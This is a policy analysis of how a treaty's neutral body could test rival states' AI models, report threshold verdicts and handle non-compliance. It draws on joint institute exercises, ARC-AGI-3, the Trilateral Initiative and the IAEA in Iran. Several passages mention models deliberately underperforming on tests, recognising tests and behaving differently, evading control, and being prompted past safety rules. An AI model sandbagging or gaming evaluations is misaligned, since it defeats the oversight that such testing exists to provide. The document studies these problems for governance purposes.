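The treaty should list the dangers to be tested for, because that list defines what a state is letting outsiders look for. A short list would be easiest to agree on. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the United States and China share approaches to testing whether models can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade control. They could do this in their official dialogue or, for less sensitive subjects, in talks between people outside government.

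The secretariat is better placed to choose the tests. Belfield likewise leaves the technical details to national safety institutes and standards organisations. Specialists can replace a test as soon as it becomes too easy. A small team can also keep the tasks secret so that developers cannot train on them, which a large board of government delegates would struggle to do for long. ARC Prize, which runs a series of reasoning tests, reports the best scores only on tasks it has held back, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

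Setting a threshold means deciding how much danger is acceptable, and governments will want to do that themselves. The board could set it on the secretariat's advice, but if the board consists of two rivals, either could deadlock it, as with votes on inspections. The IAEA can state its quantity of concern in kilograms because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb hardly changes, whereas no test score has such a fixed relation to harm.

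Brookings notes that the American process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" is classified. A government that keeps its own criteria secret may be reluctant to negotiate them with a rival.

### Different scores from friendly institutes

The best evidence on shared testing comes from a network of national institutes whose governments mostly get along. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government.

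In the first exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that their scores on school mathematics problems differed by more than 5 percentage points. The teams compared code and found that they had extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on answer length. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American score of 96.4%.

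The gap was wider on a reading test, where the American team scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. The Americans had spent more time on their instructions and asked the model to reason step by step. If a treaty had set the threshold at 80, only the American institute would have reported that the model crossed it, even though none of the three would have made a mistake.

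Singapore led a second exercise on two models with public weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Nine members prepared more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). The prompts covered five subjects: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model past its safety rules. People and an AI grader then judged whether the answers were acceptable. The human and AI judgments differed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. Often the AI grader had accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information.

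Differences in national law also caused problems. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone violate the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team found that what it described was legal in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016. A treaty limited to cyber attacks and pathogens would avoid most such disputes.

The second exercise also had a cyber part, and members agreed on its prompts and software in advance. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says this made the results quicker to review than in the first exercise.

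*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which tested AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. AI graders disagreed with human ones on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. Human graders also disagreed with each other, for example over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) ran a follow-up exercise on data leaks, partly because of such disagreements.

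In the cyber part, British, EU and Australian testers ran two models on 119 hacking tasks. They changed one setting at a time, including the prompt, the tools and the computing budget. The choice of test affected the success rate more than any of these settings did. Removing a tool or rewording the prompt made no significant difference, and doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens added almost no successes. The testers caution that stronger models might have made better use of the extra tokens.

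Some of the tests were faulty. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. On one of the two sets of tasks, a search found signs of a faulty test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. Such faults usually lower a model's score, so under a treaty they would favour the state that submitted the model. The secretariat would have to confirm that every task could be solved before using it.

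The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first agreed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026, 20 months after the network was founded. It advises testers to score every model in the same way, but allows them to adapt prompts and settings to each model when measuring what it can do. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, and it leaves most questions about testing agents to other documents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority for the next round. A cyber threshold would depend on tests of agents, and rival states would probably take longer to agree than the network's partners have.

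### How ARC-AGI-3 aged in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. Its history shows how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated, although the test does not measure a danger. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve all of the games and frontier models scored under 1%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). That summer, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) still described the games as hard for AI. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 62.7% on the standard one. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% and 70.3%, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

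An earlier version, ARC-AGI-1, lasted much longer. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on it stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024. Negotiators who had used that record to predict how long a new test would last would have greatly overestimated it.

Each Astra model's two scores come from running the same weights in two setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions.

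If a treaty had set a threshold of 50% in March 2026 without specifying the setup, whoever chose the setup would in effect have decided the result. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at the highest level of reasoning effort, which is above the threshold, but 38.6% at the medium level. On the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every level.

A commercial dispute in August 2026 concerned which settings a test should allow. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, compared with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI then reran its model with two extra settings and got 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that are open to all customers, provided that testers report the settings and the cost, but ruled out software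 built for the test.

Chollet's rule makes sense for comparing models, but it is too strict for measuring danger, because a government planning a cyber attack could build whatever software it liked. A neutral testing body should therefore count the higher score. A treaty would also change the incentives. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised the 99.9% score, but a state submitting a model for testing would have good reason to prefer 62.7%.

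The board can replace an outdated test without raising the threshold. Belfield notes that the common threshold for training computation, 10²⁶ operations, is meant to rise over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems. A rising threshold is suitable for choosing which models to test but not for limiting danger, because a model that can break into hardened networks remains dangerous after ten others can do it too. The board should move a danger limit only if the danger changes, for example because defences have improved.

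### How arms control treaties change their annexes

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a slow procedure for amending its main text and a faster one for making technical changes to its annexes. Amending the main text requires a special conference, where a majority of all members must vote in favor and none against, followed by ratification. For a technical change, the head of the secretariat evaluates the proposal and the governing board makes a recommendation. If the board recommends the change, it passes unless a member objects within 90 days. If a member objects, the full conference of members decides. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days later.

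Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first used the faster procedure to change its list of chemicals after the March 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made one proposal and Russia made another. Members adopted both in November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020. That rivals could each add to a shared list is encouraging, but the process took 27 months from the attack, while scores on the AI benchmark ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 99.9% in about six months.

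The test-ban treaty has a similar fast procedure for changing the technical details of its monitoring network, but nobody can use it until the treaty is in force. Both treaties exclude their most intrusive inspection rules from the fast procedure, so a technical update cannot give inspectors new powers.

An AI agreement could keep that division but would need to work faster. Changing the list of dangers or the inspectors' access could require a full amendment. The board could change a threshold if nobody objected within, say, 30 days, and the secretariat could replace individual tasks without a vote. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* also concludes that AI may need institutions that can adapt quickly and have strong technical expertise in their governing bodies.

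The treaty would also have to specify what happens when members cannot agree on a change. If a threshold lapsed on its review date, a state that wanted no limit could block the replacement. Keeping the old threshold in force until members adopted a new one would remove that incentive to block, though the threshold in force would sometimes be outdated.

### Tests chosen for the rival to fail

Each state knows best what it fears, so it seems fair to let each add its own tests, but rivals could choose tests that the other side will fail. If crossing a test's threshold leads to restrictions, state B gains whenever state A's model crosses it and B's own does not. B could pick an ability in which A is ahead, write the tasks in the language A's models handle best, or set the threshold just below the score it expects A's model to get.

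Governments already treat AI testing partly as a contest for influence. NIST wrote in February 2026 that, alongside high-quality measurement, CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. In July, according to Brookings, a Chinese government research academy, CAICT, invited organisations worldwide to pool their tests and testing capacity. Each side would have some reason to suspect the other's choices about testing, though neither example is evidence that anyone has rigged a test.

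The objection is weaker for tests of what a model can do than for tests of how well it behaves. If A's model can break into the kind of network B uses, B needs to know, whatever its motive for choosing the test. A biased choice does more harm when states use the results to compare their models or when B also sets the threshold. If B proposed tests but the board set the thresholds, B would be less tempted to choose biased tests.

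### Ten tests and a 5% error rate

Tests designed in good faith can also wrongly flag a safe model, and the more tests there are, the more likely this becomes. The error may come from chance in a small number of attempts, a lenient grader or a flaw in the task. The network's guidance warns, for example, that models may search for answers online or find solution files left in the test environment.

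Suppose two rival states each add five tests, and each test wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time, independently of the others. A safe model passes all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If a single flag counts as crossing the threshold, the body will flag about 40% of safe models.

Requiring two flags would cut the false alarm rate from about 40% to about 9%. The chance of exactly one false flag is 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 0.315, which leaves a chance of 1 − 0.599 − 0.315, or about 0.09, of two or more. Requiring at least one flag from A's five tests and one from B's would lower the rate to about 5%.

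Both rules miss dangerous models more often, and how much more often depends on what the tests cover. The table compares two cases. In the first, all ten tests cover the same danger and each detects it 30% of the time, perhaps because the model is underperforming. In the second, only one test covers the model's danger and detects it 80% of the time, while the other nine flag the model only by accident.

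| What counts as a crossing | Safe models flagged | Dangerous models missed, ten weak tests for one danger | Dangerous models missed, only one relevant test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 40% | 3% | 13% |
| Any two flags | 9% | 15% | 69% |
| At least one flag from each state's tests | 5% | 31% | 81% |
| One flag, confirmed by a fresh version of the same test | 2% | 39% | 35% |

The last column is the strongest argument against a general two-flag rule. A model that could help design a pathogen might be poor at hacking, so a cyber test may not flag it even if a biology test does. Requiring two flags makes sense only when the tests cover the same danger. If only one test is relevant, repeating it with fresh tasks misses about half as many dangerous models as requiring a second flag from an unrelated test.

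Agreement could also mean that both governments must accept the finding. That would be much worse for B than any rule in the table, because A could veto any result against its own model.

Real tests would not be fully independent, since they might share software, graders or prompting methods. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the false-alarm rate would stay at 5%, so 40% is close to the worst case for tests whose errors tend to coincide. But overlap also means ten tests catch fewer dangerous models than the table shows.

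### Limits on adding tests

The simplest remedy is to limit how many tests each state may add. If each state added two, the any-flag rule would flag about 19% of safe models. More accurate tests would also help, but proving their accuracy is harder. To keep the combined rate for ten tests at 5%, each test could wrongly flag only about 0.5% of safe models. To be 95% confident that a test met that standard, the secretariat would need to run it on roughly 600 different safe models without a false flag, and far fewer suitable models exist.

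A smaller trial could still expose a badly biased test. Before admitting a test, the secretariat could run it on older models from both states that both accept as safe. The treaty could also require that every test apply to both states' models, with the same effort and the same threshold. If B proposed a threshold that was unfairly easy to cross, it would then risk flagging its own model, although this would not deter B if its models were far behind.

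States could file their tests, scoring rules and proposed thresholds before the body received the new model. The network's guidance calls this preregistration and treats it as good practice in AI testing generally. Preregistration would stop B from choosing a threshold after seeing A's score, but B could still make a good guess at the score from A's earlier models.

B might object that the body would learn too much from its tests. UK AISI describes a compromise suggested by Canada's institute, in which evaluators explain a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous material, such as data on weapons or cyber attacks. The secretariat would still need to see the tasks to check them. Jointly written tests would also fit into the mutually trusted research that Shih and colleagues discuss.

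If state B wanted a test of state A's model and A still objected, the body could run the test without counting the result towards the threshold. B would get its answer, and A would not face consequences based on a test it had rejected. But A would have to let B learn more about its model than the agreed tests reveal.

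## Reporting threshold verdicts or detailed findings

The neutral testing body has to decide how much of a test's result to share with the receiving state. A one-word verdict protects the submitting state's secrets, but the receiving state cannot check it. The complete record would let the receiving state check almost everything, but it would also reveal much of what the submitting state wanted to hide.

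Nuclear arms control has a precedent for reporting only a verdict. Around 2000, American, Russian and IAEA experts designed a device that measured classified plutonium and showed the inspector only red or green lights.

### Five ways to report one result

Suppose the agreed threshold is breaking into a hardened network in at least half of all attempts, and state A's model succeeds in 12 attempts out of 12. State B would learn from a threshold verdict only that the model had reached the threshold. A band would place the success rate in a range fixed in advance, such as 75% to 100%, so B would also know that the model was well above the threshold.

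A verdict with stated confidence would also report how sure the body was, but an exact confidence figure can reveal the score. If the body reported 99% confidence that a model would succeed on more than half of a certain kind of task, anyone who knew that the test had 200 tasks could calculate a score of about 58%. A few fixed phrases, such as "crossed", "not crossed in this test" and "too close to call", would reveal less. OpenAI used a phrase of this kind during its early tests of GPT-6 Astra, when it said that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for cybersecurity.

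A summary would describe how the testers ran the test, what went wrong and what the result did not cover, but would leave out the transcripts. The full record would contain everything, just as the test-ban treaty's data centre provides all its measurements.

The table shows one workable way to divide these reports among the parties.

| Report | What it contains | Receiving states | Submitting state and developer | Public |
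|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold verdict | "Crossed" or "not crossed in this test" | Yes | Yes | If both states agree |
| Band | A range, such as 75% to 100% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Verdict with stated confidence | A verdict, or "too close to call" | Yes | Yes | If both states agree |
| Summary | Conditions, effort, faults and limits | Yes, after the submitting state has commented | Yes, in draft | A shorter version |
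| Full record | Every prompt, command, output and score | A few cleared experts, on the body's premises | Only parts that do not expose another state's test tasks | No |

Neither state could safely receive the whole record, because it would contain A's model outputs and perhaps tasks written by B's specialists.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a similar division for private audits. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. That works for a company because the full report goes to its own managers or government. In a treaty between rivals, the other state has the most reason to check the details, but it is also the reader the submitting state most wants to keep them from.

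### The Trilateral Initiative's red and green lights

The United States, Russia and the IAEA ran the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002. The IAEA was to confirm that the two countries kept their surplus weapons plutonium out of their weapons programmes. According to the IAEA, its inspectors had to be able to reach credible, independent conclusions without learning how either country designed or made its weapons.

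The IAEA's ordinary instruments would have revealed too much. Shea, who ran the agency's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the experts first looked for an instrument that could not pick up secrets at all, and found none. They decided instead to put sensitive instruments behind an information barrier, which allows something secret to be measured but releases only an agreed yes or no.

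A state would place a sealed container inside a large box, where inspectors could not see it. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, lists the three questions the device then answered:

1. Does the container hold plutonium?
2. Is the plutonium weapons-grade?
3. Is there more of it than a minimum mass set for that facility?

The device used a gamma-ray detector to settle the first two questions, since each isotope emits gamma rays of characteristic energies. Plutonium counted as weapons-grade if it contained at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. The device estimated the mass by combining the gamma-ray readings with a count of neutrons from the container.

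*Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation* explains that a green light meant the measurement was consistent with the state's declaration, and a red light meant it was not. Even three green lights would not have shown that the container held part of a warhead. Shea writes that the negotiators considered checking for warheads but decided that this would raise far greater security concerns. The device was workable partly because it checked only for consistency with the declaration.

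### Why both sides had to trust the device

The state that owned the plutonium (the host) and the inspector needed different assurances about the same machine. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* describes the host's worry that a hidden channel could leak secrets, by accident or by design. The inspector worried that the host had rigged the machine's lights.

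*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes a design whose computers had no hard drives and kept secret readings only in memory that lost its contents when the power went off. If anyone tried to get into the system during a secret measurement, a "security watchdog" cut the power.

The device also had an open mode, which displayed the full readings for plutonium that was not secret. The measuring equipment received no signal indicating which mode was on, so an inspector who had seen the device work properly in open mode had some reason to trust the lights in secure mode. *AVNG authentication features*, a presentation about the device, adds that the parties could choose the order of measurements at random, which would make it harder to rig the device for a particular container.

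Inspectors could calibrate the device only with unclassified plutonium, which might be quite unlike the secret items. Two American prototypes also developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode. Because that mode hid the diagnostic information, engineers lost a lot of time looking for the causes.

The parties also had not finished working out who should supply the equipment. Mayhew explains that if the IAEA supplied it, the host would examine it using secret methods and might reject it without explanation or never return it. If the host accepted it, the IAEA would have to make sure nobody had tampered with it during the examination. The three parties agreed that they should design, build and test the equipment together, but the project ended before they could.

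### Why the device never entered service

By November 2001, the United States and Russia were close to agreeing on a model legal agreement for the inspections. In 2002 the two governments declared the study a success and closed it, and neither submitted plutonium under the initiative afterwards. Shea blames politics. The Bush administration did not support a wider disarmament agenda that included the initiative, and Putin's government was less supportive than its predecessor. A separate agreement on disposing of plutonium had already drawn attention away.

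The project's final report found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the work. Shea, who had run the IAEA's side of the project, might be expected to take that view. Mayhew agrees that fading political support was the biggest obstacle, but lists three unresolved matters: checking the equipment, paying for the inspections, and deciding when plutonium monitoring could end. An unofficial estimate put the cost at $10 million a year, which suggests that money alone would not have stopped two nuclear powers.

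Scientists from both countries kept working on the device after 2002 and tested a prototype as late as 2010. *AVNG system demonstration* describes a version built in Sarov, a Russian centre of nuclear weapons research. This is good evidence that rival weapons laboratories can develop an information barrier together, but not that their governments would have relied on one, since neither government had to.

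The preparation also took a long time. *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a conference abstract, counts 98 joint events over six years. Mayhew argues that the plutonium project failed because it lost governments' support before the work was done. The same might happen to an AI agreement if the preparation started only after governments had become interested.

### A barrier around an AI model

Protected hardware that runs a test and releases only the result is an information barrier for AI. Testers could borrow the idea of an open mode by first running a model with public weights and looking at everything, then running A's secret model on the same equipment and seeing only the verdict. But a model might recognise the test and behave differently, whereas plutonium emits the same radiation in both modes.

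Hidden faults would also do more damage in AI testing. In the national institutes' joint exercises, testers found broken tasks by reading the records of failed attempts. If the barrier hid those records, a broken tool would look the same as a weak model. Langner and colleagues suggested letting only the host see error codes when the plutonium device failed. In an AI test, only A would then know that a fault had lowered its model's score, and A would have little reason to report the fault.

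The two tests are also meant to prove opposite things. Russia and the United States would have used the plutonium device to show that they had put plutonium under monitoring. A state that submits an AI model usually wants to show that the model lacks an ability. It is hard to make an empty container look like several kilograms of plutonium, but a developer can train a capable model to fail the test.

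*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated a way to confirm that two objects are identical without trusting electronics or revealing the shape or composition of either object. It used neutrons and detectors filled with a special emulsion. Comparing hashes can already confirm that two AI models are identical without revealing them, but it doesn't show what a model can do.

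### How often chance produces the wrong verdict

Even an honestly run test sometimes gives the wrong verdict. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate, and A's model would succeed on 45% of all possible tasks of the agreed kind. The correct verdict is "not crossed". But the body can test the model on only a sample of those tasks, and the model may succeed on more than half of the sample.

If a model has a true success rate p on n independent tasks, the standard deviation of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true rate of 45% and 200 tasks, this is about 3.5 percentage points. The model reaches a 50% threshold if its score is at least 5 points (1.4 standard deviations) too high, which happens about 8% of the time. With only 50 tasks, the standard deviation is about 7 points and the verdict is wrong about 24% of the time. A model with a true rate of 55% is wrongly placed below the threshold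 equally often.

Adding tasks reduces the error slowly, and reaching 1% would take about 540 tasks. But a model far from the threshold needs few. If its true rate were 30%, even the 50-task test would wrongly report a crossing less than 1% of the time. If B receives only the verdict, it can't tell a clear case from one decided almost by chance.

Allowing the body to answer "too close to call" would solve part of this problem. With 200 tasks, it could give that answer for any score between about 43% and 57%. The model with a true rate of 45% would then almost never get a false "crossed" verdict, but about 70% of its tests would be inconclusive. Governments might find that frustrating, and a treaty would have to specify whether an inconclusive result leads to a longer test.

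The Trilateral experts chose how many containers to check based on what size of error would matter. They assumed a state could gain a strategic advantage by taking back about 1% of the monitored stock. Negotiators on AI testing could similarly agree on how large an error they could tolerate and set the number of tasks accordingly. More tasks would reduce errors from chance, but not those from weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance.

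### Seven questions that reveal a score

Threshold verdicts can also reveal a model's approximate score if the receiving state may request several and choose a new threshold each time. Suppose A's model scored 63%. B first tries 50% and learns that the score is higher, then tries 75% and learns that it is lower. B next tries 62.5%, halfway between the two, and continues to halve the remaining range. After seven answers, B knows that the score lies between 62.5% and about 63.3%.

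Each answer halves the range, so seven answers divide the scale into 128 parts, each less than one percentage point wide. B would learn the score almost exactly from yes-or-no answers alone. B would still not know the model's true ability that precisely, because a 200-task test has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

The treaty could prevent this by fixing the threshold before the test and allowing only one verdict per danger for each model. Every receiving state would have to get the same verdict. Otherwise, states could ask about different thresholds and compare the answers.

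Even threshold verdicts would leak some information. If the body tested A's models every three months, B would learn roughly when they first crossed the threshold, and so how quickly A was improving. B needs that information for its security, so A could hardly object. A would have a stronger objection if B proposed five nearly identical hacking tests with thresholds at 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80%, because the five verdicts together would reveal the band that A's score fell in.

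### What a verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra would have left out

AISI published its report on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December 2026. Both models had broken into AISI's hardest range in every completed run. If a treaty had set the threshold at breaking into a hardened network unaided, a neutral testing body could have reported only "crossed" for each model.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out several reasons from the published report to read the result with care, besides the models' cyber safeguards being off. The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching it, so the test could not show whether the models would have escaped detection. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users.

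A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but in effect they began like an attacker who already had a foothold. A verdict would therefore depend on how the treaty defined its threshold. The result was strong if the threshold was taking over a network after gaining a foothold, but the test did not show that either model could break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

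Leaving out other details would have made the models look less capable than they were. AISI described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and reported that both models did original security research, building their own tools and testing their own hypotheses, which it had not seen a model do in its ranges before. A receiving state would probably worry more about a model that invents attacks than about one that repeats known ones, but a threshold verdict would be the same for both.

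The two models would also have received the same verdict despite a large difference in cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for a successful run was about $168, against $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore attempt about 2.5 times as many networks with the newer model.

The verdicts would also have left out how strong the evidence was. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on this network is unlikely, at the usual 95% confidence level, to be below about 78%. GPT-5.6 Sol never got in, but AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, and a verdict of "not crossed" would not have shown that uncertainty.

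### Counting rules and hidden progress

A verdict can depend heavily on the counting rule. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at AISI's earlier range, so it crossed the line if any success counts but not if the rule requires success in half of all attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI's more informative conclusion that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access.

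A series of verdicts can also conceal rapid progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on tests that the security firm carried out with OpenAI. In one set of 226 hacking challenges, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). With a threshold of 50%, both models would have fallen below the line, and B would not have known that the score had more than doubled. Reporting the scores in bands would have shown B the increase.

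Even a company's one-word rating can combine different abilities. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity by exploiting unknown flaws in many real-world systems, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI's result is mainly evidence of the ability to devise new attacks, and a government preparing its defences would want to know which ability it faced.

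### The arguments for verdicts and for detail

Threshold verdicts are much easier for a submitting state to accept than detailed findings. They hide the submitting state's methods and exact scores from its rival, and the rival's test tasks from the submitting state. They also make it simpler to attach agreed consequences to a result, because the parties don't have to debate what a long report means.

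But B would have to trust the testers a great deal, because it could not see whether they had made a serious effort, whether a tool had broken or whether the score was close to the threshold. The inspectors in the Trilateral Initiative would at least have been able to watch their device work in open mode. If the neutral testing body issued only verdicts, one mistaken "not crossed" verdict, once discovered, could destroy confidence in all the others, since nobody outside the body could check them.

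Detailed findings would let B's specialists reach their own conclusions and could also help B protect itself. After AISI published its December results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin reported. A bare verdict might have been enough to prompt that warning, but to know what to fix, defenders need some idea of how the model got in.

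The same information would help attackers, and B might be one of them. More detail would also give A more to dispute. A state in OpenAI's position could have used the setup error to demand that the body throw out the whole result, even though the models had shown abilities that no earlier model had shown in AISI's ranges. It would be better to handle this risk by agreeing in advance on which faults invalidate a test than by hiding a fault from the state that has to rely on the result.

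The body could resolve much of the conflict by reporting a threshold verdict with a full description of the test, including its faults, while withholding details about the model. The description would cover the starting access, the number of runs, the budget, the tools, the absence of defenders and the state of the safeguards. B needs nearly all of these facts to interpret a verdict, and they reveal little about how A built its model. The body would withhold the exact score, the methods of attack and the transcripts, which A most needs to protect. For the Astra models, such a report would have given B every important caveat without any attack code.

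Cost is harder to classify. It depends on the model, but it also determines how many attacks a state could afford. B would learn most of what it needed from a broad range, such as "under $1,000 per success".

B would still be relying on the body's description of the test. To check it, a few experts chosen by B and accepted by A could read the full record on the body's premises and report only whether they agreed with the verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends something similar for a company's most sensitive information, which only part of the audit team would see, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The experts would remember what they read, so A would probably insist on having only a few and on excluding anyone who worked on B's own models.

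Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both states might eventually carry out evaluations and reveal only the conclusion. Such a system could examine thousands of transcripts for broken tools or weak prompting and then be erased, unlike a human expert. They caution that this depends on favourable developments in AI. Both states would also have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the system, a problem the Trilateral experts had not fully solved for a much simpler machine.

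## What follows an adverse finding

A treaty on AI testing would need rules for when a model crosses a threshold and for when a state refuses to let the neutral testing body run the test. The IAEA has faced the nuclear equivalent of both in Iran, where it found traces of undeclared material and later lost access to the country's main nuclear sites.

### From the inspectors' report to the Security Council

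The IAEA's director general reports inspectors' findings to the agency's 35-state Board of Governors. The board decides whether the inspected state has broken its safeguards agreement and calls on it to remedy any breach. Under the agency's statute, the board must then report the breach to all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. Four Western governments stressed this duty in a joint statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026).

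On 31 May 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that three undeclared locations had been part of a secret nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the agency also saw "no credible indications" that such a programme was still active. On 12 June the agency's board found that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over the undeclared material amounted to non-compliance. Nineteen states voted in favour and 11 abstained, while Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), put off the report to the Security Council.

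Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at its Fordow plant, DW reported. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, 13 June, and the United States joined the campaign. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA had planned to inspect an enrichment plant at Isfahan that day because Iran had just declared it, but the inspection never took place.

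The board let four more meetings pass without reporting Iran to the Security Council. At the last of these, in June 2026, it noted that the agency could no longer draw any conclusion about material Iran had previously declared, including a large amount of highly enriched uranium (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). It voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, 454 days after the finding of non-compliance, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions.

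The referral imposed no sanctions by itself. The Security Council discussed it seven weeks later, at a meeting where Grossi again asked for access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China could veto any penalty. In November, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the only inspections of the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Iran says the strikes have made safe access impossible. The Western governments, citing Grossi, reply that no technical obstacle remains.

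The same procedure achieved much more 20 years earlier. After the board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some nuclear work and then imposed several rounds of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). No permanent member used its veto to protect Iran in 2006. An AI treaty that relied on the Security Council would be weaker still, because the United States and China both have a veto.

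### What the agency found and what governments concluded

In June 2025 the board stated that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. This does not mean that Iran had diverted any. Al-Monitor (2026) points out that the finding of non-compliance concerned old uranium traces, whereas the later dispute is about access to the bombed sites.

The agency also knew that, before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Grossi said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. Fox News' *IAEA chief on alarming state of Iran's nuclear program* quotes him as saying in June 2025 that the agency had no "tangible proof" of a plan to make one.

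Governments drew their own conclusions about intent. Western officials suspect that the old traces come from a secret weapons programme that lasted until 2003, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Iran says its programme has always been peaceful. According to Okaz, Iran's foreign ministry accused Grossi of giving Israel a pretext for the attack, and Grossi replied that military action was a political decision and that the agency's evidence could not justify it.

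The timing does not show that the board's resolution caused the strikes, since a campaign of that size takes far longer than a day to prepare. But a government deciding whether to open its data centres to inspectors would probably remember that the bombing began on the day of a planned inspection. An AI treaty could reduce the fear of attack by keeping data centre locations out of the reports that other states receive. The body should also report "could not test" separately from "crossed", so that nobody could present a refusal as proof of a dangerous model.

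### Brundage's argument, and the case for an agreed fact

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* while the bombing was under way. He argues that the IAEA already has the access and credibility that a similar body for AI would need, and that hardly anyone doubted the agency's main conclusions about Iran. Those conclusions did not prevent war, because inspectors can establish that a state is breaking the rules, but their findings do not determine how other states should respond if it refuses to stop.

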